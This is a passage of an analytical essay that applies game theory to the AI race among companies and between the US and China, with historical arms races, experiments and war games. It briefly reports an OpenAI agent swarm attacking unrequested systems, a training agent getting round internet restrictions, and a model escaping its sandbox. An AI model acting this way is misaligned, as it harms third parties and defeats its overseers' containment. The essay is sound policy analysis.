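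A shareholder who sells is paid by another investor and takes nothing out of the company, so a fall in share prices is not yet a run. It becomes dangerous when a company has to issue new shares or replace old loans. Anthropic still raised money during the sell-off by selling shares to the public for the first time in November. The price fell below its $83 offer price soon afterwards but had recovered to almost $99 by 30 November, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

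The Bank of England's warning that month was about debt. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). For example, financing is circular when a chipmaker invests in a developer that uses the money to buy its chips. If the developer gets into financial trouble, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a customer, and its lenders may become more cautious.

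A run on AI financing would slow the race but would be a poor substitute for restraint. Companies short of cash might cut safety research or rush out a product to impress investors before the money ran out. Companies with large profits from other businesses could keep racing, with fewer competitors.

### Nine hours in September

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, stated that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the heads of the companies adopted its title two months later. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. Fudenberg and Koh counted more than 1,300 signatures by September.

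In August, some observers thought the leading labs had already slowed down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the moment to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He admitted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow. Drivers slow down under a yellow flag because officials would punish anyone who didn't.

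On the morning of 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the recent acceleration of AI. The other was that during the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet if it was just as misaligned. He explained that he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that researchers could now use the time well.

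If he is right, the payoff from restraint has risen since 2023. That could have turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, even if the companies trust each other no more than they did then.

According to Berkowitz, Musk wrote that "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, although he had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work. In an interview released that day, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because it had too much safety work to do.

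Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether it was keeping its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever the others did. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Altman said OpenAI would match that promise. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This was harder because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, and Amodei wanted the US government to grant an exemption. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

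The heads of the companies quickly agreed on a way to monitor each other, which would be useful in either game, but put off the slowdown itself.

### What the critics doubted

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show they were only after "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies, or were trying to influence the election. Fudenberg and Koh write that Cory Doctorow and Horowitz also warned that government intervention could mainly protect existing firms' profits. Karpf asked whether an industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market.

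Sacks's test doesn't work as he intended. In a coordination game, a company that sincerely wants everybody to slow down will keep going if it expects the others to. Its failure to slow down unilaterally therefore does not show that it was lying.

Martin made a related mistake in the Council on Foreign Relations article. He said the companies were in a kind of prisoner's dilemma because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without assurance that the other would not take advantage. But if that assurance is all they need to slow down, they are in a coordination game.

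Martin also thought that the stock market gave companies a strong reason not to follow through, and AI shares did fall in the days after the essay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) quotes Altman as accepting that the shift towards safety would have a cost. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that some start-ups that buy AI from the two companies were also worried. So the endorsements were not quite cheap talk. But a fall in all AI shares hurts companies that plan to race as well as those that plan to hold back, so a company's acceptance of it does not show which it plans to do.

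### OpenAI's pause was a different matter

On 20 September, eight days after the essays and endorsements, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because of an accident rather than the agreement. An AI agent in a training run had got round the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI resumed on 1 October and now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

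OpenAI had also paused some training before Amodei's essay. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the pause came in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

A company in any of the games in the earlier sections might stop when it loses control of its own system, because an escaped model can harm its developer even if every rival has stopped. The decision to contain such a model is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if its rivals slowed down. The pauses do show that a leading company can halt its most advanced training for a week or two and start again, but not whether it would accept a longer halt for the sake of an agreement.

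### What had changed by December

Anthropic took its clearest steps on 30 November, when it delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Constantin reports that the company wanted time to improve the models' alignment and to protect their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. Amodei stressed that no security incident caused the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

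Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay gives up half of it. In a plain prisoner's dilemma, no company would delay. But a leader can give up part of its lead and still be ahead, and Anthropic may gain from the delay if it prevents a theft or an embarrassing failure. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the news.

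Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better models. Amodei wants the law to make every company wait 60 to 90 days. So the wait Anthropic accepted alone is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. A company that feared its rivals but preferred mutual restraint would behave this way, but so would one that wanted a law to hold back its competitors and needed to set an example, which is roughly what Sacks suspected.

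OpenAI responded the same day with another statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also praised commercial competition for driving progress. Amodei had already announced his delay, but Lotz's account of the essay mentions no matching delay at OpenAI. Constantin notes that Google DeepMind had said the day before that self-improvement was behind the latest leap in its Gemini models. Anthropic wants to slow that process, but Google could not have been reacting to the delay because Amodei had not yet announced it.

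Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic provokes the race it warns about. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set a good example from second place, and that by racing to superintelligence Anthropic prompts others to do the same. If he is right, Anthropic could do more for restraint by giving up its lead than by announcing short delays while keeping it.

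The September episode changed what companies did, but mostly at Anthropic, and mostly in ways small enough for a leader to keep its lead. The companies' statements and small steps since then are consistent with a willingness to slow down together if each could rely on the others. They do not rule out a prisoner's dilemma, because no company has yet had to decide how to respond to a rival whose restraint it could verify. Anthropic's delay may provide such a case if the evaluators now working inside the company can confirm that pretraining has not begun. Its rivals would then know that they had at least six weeks to catch up or slow down themselves.

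## Are the United States and China racing because of what each believes about the other?

The last of Amodei's three steps, an agreement with authoritarian states, depends on governments. Donald Trump ruled out any slowdown a week after Amodei proposed it. *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (Ma, 2026) quotes his promise that the government would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the AI industry. He also called the fear that superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax, according to *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (CBS News). China's leader, Xi Jinping, sounded more cautious when he visited Washington five days later. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that he called for AI to stay "under human control".

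Neither remark tells us what the speaker would do if the other country held back. Their policies tell us a little more.

### Plans, money and chips

The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and promised fewer rules, faster permits for data centres and help with exporting American AI to allies. In November 2025, Trump added the Genesis Mission, which opens the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data to AI research. But most of the money comes from companies. The four biggest planned to spend roughly $650 billion in 2026, far more than the federal budget for AI. Chinese commitments looked much smaller in early 2025, when Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years and a new state-backed AI fund started with 60 billion yuan.

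Washington also tries to slow China down. It has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in mid-November 2026 it moved to restrict Chinese companies from renting such chips abroad. Foreign data centres with Chinese customers must now identify who uses their chips, and sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need extra licences, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

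Yet Nvidia may still sell China its second-tier chip, the H200. Hyams (2026) argues in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* that an administration truly worried about China would not be arming it with such chips. Supporters reply that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

### Three meetings and a hotline

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, China announced a dialogue on AI, but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the United States had issued no similar statement.

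In September, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House said that both sides had adopted "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for all AI, but the Chinese text still uses "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026, quotes both texts). It was unclear what would count as an incident, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

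At the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the United States and China agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this promise had nothing to do with competition over AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two countries also planned to exchange methods for testing models before release. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

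A warning channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's escaped AI agent for an attack. In RAND's model, it could also make restraint unsustainable, because the shared cost c includes the risk of war. If the channel lowers c from 20 to 15 in the running example, a race becomes less dangerous for both countries, but restraint is no longer an equilibrium, since by our calculation it requires c above 16. The channel is still worth having if the countries are going to race anyway.

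### Does Beijing want AGI?

Several Chinese companies are clearly pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University have argued from Chinese documents that state-backed institutes in Beijing and Wuhan are pursuing AGI too, partly by routes other than large language models. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Jacob Helberg, one of its members, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

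Other evidence suggests that the Chinese leadership cares more about putting AI to use than about reaching AGI. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI should be strongly oriented towards applications. That August, the government's "AI Plus" plan set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It has no comparable target for reaching AGI. This fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that the evidence did not show China racing to AGI.

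China's chip purchases also suggest that it is planning for a longer contest. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". A government that expected AGI within two years would probably buy every good chip it could get, rather than accept worse chips now to become self-sufficient later.

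It is hard to tell whether China doesn't want to race or can't. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. According to Hyams, Chinese companies own only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The export controls may be slowing China, but they also make it harder to know what China would do if it had enough chips.

### Would either government hold back?

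American officials give two reasons for staying ahead, and they imply different answers about whether beliefs about China drive the race. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That reason would be much weaker if China held back. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A president who values the lead for its own sake would still want it if China paused.

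If Trump means what he said about the hoax, he must also think that a race costs very little. The RAND model weighs the risks as each country perceives them, so two governments can disagree about c. Suppose that Washington puts it at 5 and Beijing at 40. With the payoffs of the running example, our calculation gives:

| | Shared cost it sees | Gain from racing if the other holds back | Gain from racing if the other races |
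|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington** | 5 | +11 | +16 |
| **Beijing** | 40 | −24 | +16 |

Washington races regardless of what it believes about Beijing. Beijing would rather hold back, but joins in because it correctly expects Washington to race. Neither has misjudged the other, and more trust would change nothing. To stop this race, someone would have to persuade Washington that AGI is dangerous. We made up the value of 40, but there are signs that Beijing worries about AI. Hyams cites an argument by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule and needs tighter control.

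The table also raises a difficulty for the theory. In RAND's model, a country always joins a race that its rival has started. If China is really putting adoption first while American companies sprint toward AGI, then China has not joined the race, contrary to the model. Perhaps its leaders don't expect AGI soon, or think they can live with coming second. In either case, the United States is racing alone, and Americans who believe China is sprinting too are mistaken. But if only a chip shortage is holding China back, it is already racing and is losing.

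People who find a Chinese lead intolerable have a reason to race even if China isn't racing today. Amodei argues that Chinese projects would take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with drones. He therefore wants American companies to slow down by no more than their lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Turning a better model into drones also takes minerals, factories and engineers. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead might make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, and so provoke the conflict the lead was meant to prevent.

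In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, because nobody could test such an attack beforehand and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons. So even a country with a huge advantage from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, coming second is less terrible than Amodei fears, and both countries have less to gain from racing.

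Hyams goes further and calls the China argument a "self-serving con". He notes that many of its loudest supporters have money in AI. (He is on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails.) He expects China to slow down if the United States does, because Chinese companies advance largely by distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. The governments wouldn't need to trust each other for this to happen, because Chinese companies would simply have less to copy. A rival that relies on copying could still catch up with a leader that slowed down, but it would find overtaking much harder. If Hyams is right about how much Chinese companies depend on copying, Amodei's limit on how far America can slow may be too strict.

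Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* blame mutual distrust. Less distrust would help if both governments wanted to hold back together. On the public evidence, the Chinese government might want to, but the Trump administration doesn't.

### When earlier fears proved wrong

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb drove much of the early American and British work on atomic weapons. Germany did have a uranium project, but by 1942 its army had concluded that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war, and the project stayed small. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

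The Manhattan Project continued after the threat of a German bomb turned out not to be real. Joseph Rotblat, who had joined because of that threat, left at the end of 1944 when he heard this, and hardly anyone followed him. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then it had other reasons to finish, including the war with Japan, rivalry with the Soviet Union and the $2 billion it had spent.

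This was a misjudgement, because the American effort to build an atomic bomb did not lead Germany to make a similar one. It did help to start a Soviet effort. In 1942, the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

The "missile gap" came closer to creating the rival Americans feared. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out rockets like sausages. Satellite photographs helped correct it, and in September 1961 American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers, though it probably had even fewer.

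The United States had deployed 1,054 intercontinental missiles by 1967. That year, Robert McNamara, defence secretary throughout the build-up, said that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Planners had better information about the missiles the Soviet Union already had, but they still had to guess how many it would build later. The Air Force and its supporters in Congress also wanted more missiles for their own reasons. The Soviet Union, now far behind, built rapidly and overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles by about 1970. The first forecast was false, but the American response to it helped cause a real Soviet build-up.

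That later race may have been only partly self-fulfilling, because the two countries seem to have been willing to stop together on launchers but not on warheads. In 1972, they agreed to freeze the number of their launchers, which satellites could count, and they largely kept to the agreement. But both then put more warheads on each missile.

Before the First World War, Britain feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its construction of dreadnoughts, a new type of battleship. In 1909, ministers warned that Germany might have 17 by the spring of 1912, and Britain ordered eight in a single year. When that spring came, Germany had about half of the 17. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the larger order as a minister, later wrote in *The World Crisis* that there had been no secret dreadnoughts. But Britain was right that Germany was building its fleet mainly against the Royal Navy, so it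 still had a reason to compete after the number was corrected.

As head of the navy, Churchill then came close to running our test. In March 1912, he proposed a "naval holiday". If Germany built none of the three large ships it planned for 1913, Britain would not build its five in reply. Each side could easily have seen whether the other was complying, because a battleship under construction is hard to hide. Kaiser Wilhelm answered that such arrangements were possible only between allies, and Germany turned down later versions too.

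Germany may have refused a naval holiday because of the terms, not because it preferred racing to mutual restraint. A holiday would have frozen Britain's lead, and Germany had wanted a promise of British neutrality in return for limiting its fleet. If the United States offered China a freeze today, a Chinese refusal would be ambiguous for the same reason. The naval race eased after 1912, mostly because Germany needed the money for its army.

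In all three cases, the competition continued after the mistake about the rival's progress came to light. This may partly reflect which races people remember, since few would remember one that better information had stopped in its first year. Still, the cases suggest that proof of China's focus on adoption would have changed American policy more easily in 2023 than now, when companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars and both governments have tied AI to national security.

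### A race that includes sabotage

Root's June 2026 RAND paper models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games. It starts with the one-shot sabotage game described earlier, then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition gives the countries stronger reasons to compete and makes the situation less stable.

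Only the last extension offers a way out of the race. It adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI to others. These risks could make cooperation worthwhile, at least to support nonproliferation. But nonproliferation would not necessarily slow the race, because the two countries could agree to keep AGI from everyone else while still racing each other.

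Root's first game is not a self-fulfilling race by our test, since either country would sabotage its rival even if it knew the rival was cooperating. The later risks can change this only if both governments believe in them, because a government that thinks they are a hoax is still playing one of the earlier games.

Other analysts would change some elements of Root's account. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that either country could credibly threaten to sabotage the other's AI programme. Fearon's argument would rule out the most extreme wonder weapon, one that allows a disarming first strike. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe. If Beijing wrongly thought that Washington was close to such a weapon, it might still attack first.

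In another chapter, Sarah Kreps concludes from this that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow, murky one. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is itself the danger, because rivals already cut corners on safety. Openness might calm fears about rivals without speeding up the race, but Kreps and colleagues don't settle whether competitors would ever be that open.

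### Companies cite China and governments cite companies

American companies have often cited China to argue against limits. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could use any data while American ones lacked fair use of copyrighted works, the race would be "effectively over". Amodei wants rules that would slow his own company, but when he explained why they could go only so far, he wrote that he agreed "with Secretary Bessent" about the danger of a Chinese lead.

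Governments learn much of what they know about AI from the companies. At a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race" in May 2025, senators asked executives how far ahead of China they were. Altman said it was hard to say, but "not a huge amount of time". He may well have been right, but he was also asking for lighter regulation, and a small lead supported that request better than a large one would have. When Helberg sat on the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, he was also advising the head of Palantir, which sells software to the American military.

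People in both countries have also taken a company's product as evidence of what the rival country could do, whatever that country's government intended. In May 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, in China. Two months later, the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It had started preparing the plan before the match, but many Chinese observers remember the AlphaGo matches as a Sputnik moment. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

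This can keep both races going even if many of the people involved would like to stop. American companies say they can't slow down much without the government's help, which the government refuses to give because of China. Chinese officials see American companies speeding up with the US president's blessing while Washington cuts off China's supply of chips, so they have good reason to support Chinese developers. American companies can then point to Chinese progress as a reason not to slow down.

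The companies and the American government can each say, without lying, that the other or China leaves them no choice. The government is in the best position to break this cycle because it could restrain all the leading American companies at once. If it did, people could test the claim that "the Chinese won't pause" by watching whether China kept putting adoption first.

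## What do experiments and war games show?

Experimenters can rerun small-scale contests with different beliefs on each side, because they set the payoffs and decide what the players know about each other. Nobody can do this with the real contest between the United States and China.

### A technology race for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end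 won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of getting nothing. The loser faced no such risk and kept the points from each round.

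The experimenters had registered two predictions in advance. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict how people played. Neither prediction held. People chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels, and 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group, which the experimenters added later.

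The payoffs show why these results are hard to interpret. Suppose first that each player chooses one course and sticks to it. The formulas in the paper then give these gains, in points, from always choosing Unsafe instead of always choosing Safe:

| Maximum risk | Gain if the rival is always Safe | Gain if the rival is always Unsafe | Equilibria | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +50.4 | +55.8 | Racing only | Racing |
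| 60% | −10.4 | +21.8 | Racing and restraint | Racing |
| 90% | −46.8 | +1.4 | Racing and restraint | Restraint |

Both equilibria exist when the maximum risk is between about 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, so a race could be self-fulfilling in the 60 and 90 per cent groups. The experiment does not show that people raced because they expected their rivals to, since the experimenters did not vary those expectations and asked about them only after the race.

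Risk dominance did not predict the result either. By our calculation, it favours racing when the maximum is below about 66 per cent and restraint when it is above, but people played the same way in both cases. This is only mild evidence against the theory, because everyone had read the same instructions, and with common knowledge of the payoffs either equilibrium could have occurred in both groups.

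Real participants could also change course during the race. A player who chooses Unsafe once and then always Safe finishes half a step ahead of a rival who is always Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that one Unsafe choice carries a 10 per cent risk and wins the player the whole prize instead of half. When Fernández Domingos and Han add strategies that copy the rival's last move, always choosing Safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 60 per cent, both players race in every remaining equilibrium. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is to start Safe and then copy the rival. On this analysis, neither group was in a self-fulfilling race, and the two should have behaved very differently.

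After the planned tests failed, the experimenters looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The rival's last move was the most robust predictor of an Unsafe choice. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just chosen it, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. Falling behind also made people more likely to choose Unsafe, which is the finding in the paper's title, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the effect was statistically significant only if the analysis also accounted for each person's first move.

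Even the response to rivals is less certain than it looks. It narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe play than others, so some of the apparent copying may come from differences between pairs. Copying alone also wouldn't show that players treated the game as a coordination game, since people might copy a rival in a prisoner's dilemma too. The evidence would be stronger if players copied more at 60 and 90 per cent than at 10 per cent, where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, but the published analysis pools the three groups.

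The biggest difference between the experiment and an AGI race is that a setback hurt only the winner, who lost a couple of pounds. In the RAND model, one country's haste endangers both. We can therefore learn something from the experiment about the fear of losing a prize, but nothing about the fear of a shared catastrophe. People might take more care if their haste could hurt someone else, or less if they thought a reckless rival would cause the disaster anyway.

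### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play this game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, people 56 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 per cent. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

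Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent, which is much closer to the theory than people's choices were. GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average, but the rival's last move, the best predictor of people's choices, hardly helped to predict the model's.

These results may reflect the prompts more than the models. When the researchers told models how much risk to accept, Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher under the boldest instruction than under the most cautious. They also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Simulated races between language models are thus a poor substitute for experiments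 with people, even when the averages match.

### Does fear spread in a laboratory?

Other experiments test the theory behind the bank-run comparison more directly, without mentioning AI. *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict* (Khan, 2017) reviews several of them. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) compared coordination games with and without complete information and found a small but significant difference, although in theory it could have been large.

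Schmidt and colleagues (2003) found that people responded to changes in which equilibrium was the better bet, but not significantly to changes in how much more the good equilibrium paid. This supports using risk dominance to predict behavior. However, when Cabrales and colleagues (2007) gave players slightly inaccurate private information about the payoffs, as in a global game, players took 50 rounds to settle on what the theory predicts, and companies and governments will not get that much practice for AGI.

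Khan also ran an experiment on Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which fear of a few committed racers spreads to everyone. At the University of Birmingham, 160 participants each played once for real money. The choices had neutral labels, so nobody knew that one stood for arming. On average, a tenth of the players were "aggressive" and gained by arming whatever their rival did. Another 40 per cent were "fairly aggressive", and half were "normal" players, for whom arming was expensive. In some sessions, Khan lowered that cost so that fear would spread to the normal players too. In some sessions, pairs could write to each other before choosing.

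| Players who armed | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Fear should stop before normal players | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Fear should reach everyone | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

The difference between 22 and 26 is not statistically significant. Khan suggests that participants may not have managed the long chain of reasoning about what others think. The test was also weak. By our calculation, even with the lower cost, a normal player who expected only the two tougher types to arm would do exactly as well by holding back. The model therefore gave such players barely any reason to arm out of fear, so the lack of a clear effect in the laboratory is only weak evidence against it. If only the tougher types had armed, we would expect about 20 out of 40, which is close to both results.

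The messages had a very large effect, larger than self-interest can easily explain. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, the fairly tough players admit to being hawks, but in Khan's game they would do better to pose as doves and then arm. Participants could write whatever they liked, and most pairs apparently reached an understanding and kept to it.

Keeping the promise cost players little. By our calculation, an aggressive player gave up £1 by holding back against a peaceful rival. A fairly aggressive one gave up about 25p on average, if only aggressive players armed. Many people will pay that much to keep their word to a stranger, so the result is weak evidence of whether a company would give up a lead worth billions or a government would accept a military disadvantage. Khan also cites McBride and Skaperdas's objection that conflicts between countries develop over time in ways that repeating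 a laboratory game cannot reproduce.

Talk has not always worked this well, even for small sums. Clark and colleagues (2001) found that agreements were fragile when each player wanted the other to cooperate whatever they planned to do themselves, the situation that made Aumann doubt such promises. The results may differ partly because Clark's players could send only a fixed statement of what they intended to do, while Khan's could write freely.

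Khan also tested Baliga and Sjöström's theory of provocation, in which a third party's hawkish statement sets two wary players against each other. More players chose the aggressive option in some sessions with hawkish advice, but the differences were not significant. Participants may have ignored the adviser, which the theory allows.

### Forty-three rehearsals

War games are less controlled than laboratory experiments, but their setting is more realistic. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies. Each turn, they divide their research effort between projects and take political actions, some in secret. The most advanced technology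 in the game is roughly AGI, and a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

When all research was public, the company teams in the war games almost always ended up racing. They told governments that safety was important, then often neglected it themselves. The racing is evidence against Gan's prediction that immediate publication would slow a race. A team could apparently still hope to be the first to use the published research.

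Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. After such a treaty, the facilitator could ask each party privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one would not. A team might break a treaty to win or because it expected another team to cheat, and the game does not separate the two motives. The final turns also left little time for retaliation.

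In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to delay, but no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern. Some games included a pause before anyone had built such a system, and those tended to end better. Fear of coming second led teams to rush, and in quite a few other games it also led the losing side to attack the leader to stop it from finishing.

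The organisers acknowledge the limits of this evidence. The same three people helped design the game, ran it, ruled on what players' actions achieved and interpreted the results. They describe frequencies with words such as "few" and "almost always", and filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and one of their aims was to make players more aware of the dangers.

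Most players were young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, and many worked in AI or were training to. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The players raced even though such people might be expected to be more cautious than the average executive. They also knew that nobody would die from a bad dice roll, and the game gave each team conditions for winning.

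A player told to act as Microsoft or the Chinese government has to imagine what it would do. If players assume that real companies race, their teams will race too, so the games are better evidence of what people expect from AI developers than of what developers would do. Those expectations still matter, because a self-fulfilling race would start from them. At least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge of AI, and four were for AI companies.

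## Which interventions would move players to the safer equilibrium?

Diamond's bank could prevent a run by announcing that it will pay the first 25 people in the queue and then close until its investments mature. Patient depositors would then be sure of their $1.813 and have no reason to queue. But if 35 people need cash instead of the expected 25, ten of them go without.

Deposit insurance avoids this problem because a government promises to pay whatever the bank cannot. More than 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Federal insurance began in January 1934, and only nine insured banks failed that year, though the government had also kept many weak banks shut in 1933. Insurance has to cover the depositors who might run. At Silicon Valley Bank it covered only a small part of the deposits, and customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day in March 2023.

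Both remedies work by changing what depositors expect, so they rarely cost anything unless the bank's investments have gone bad.

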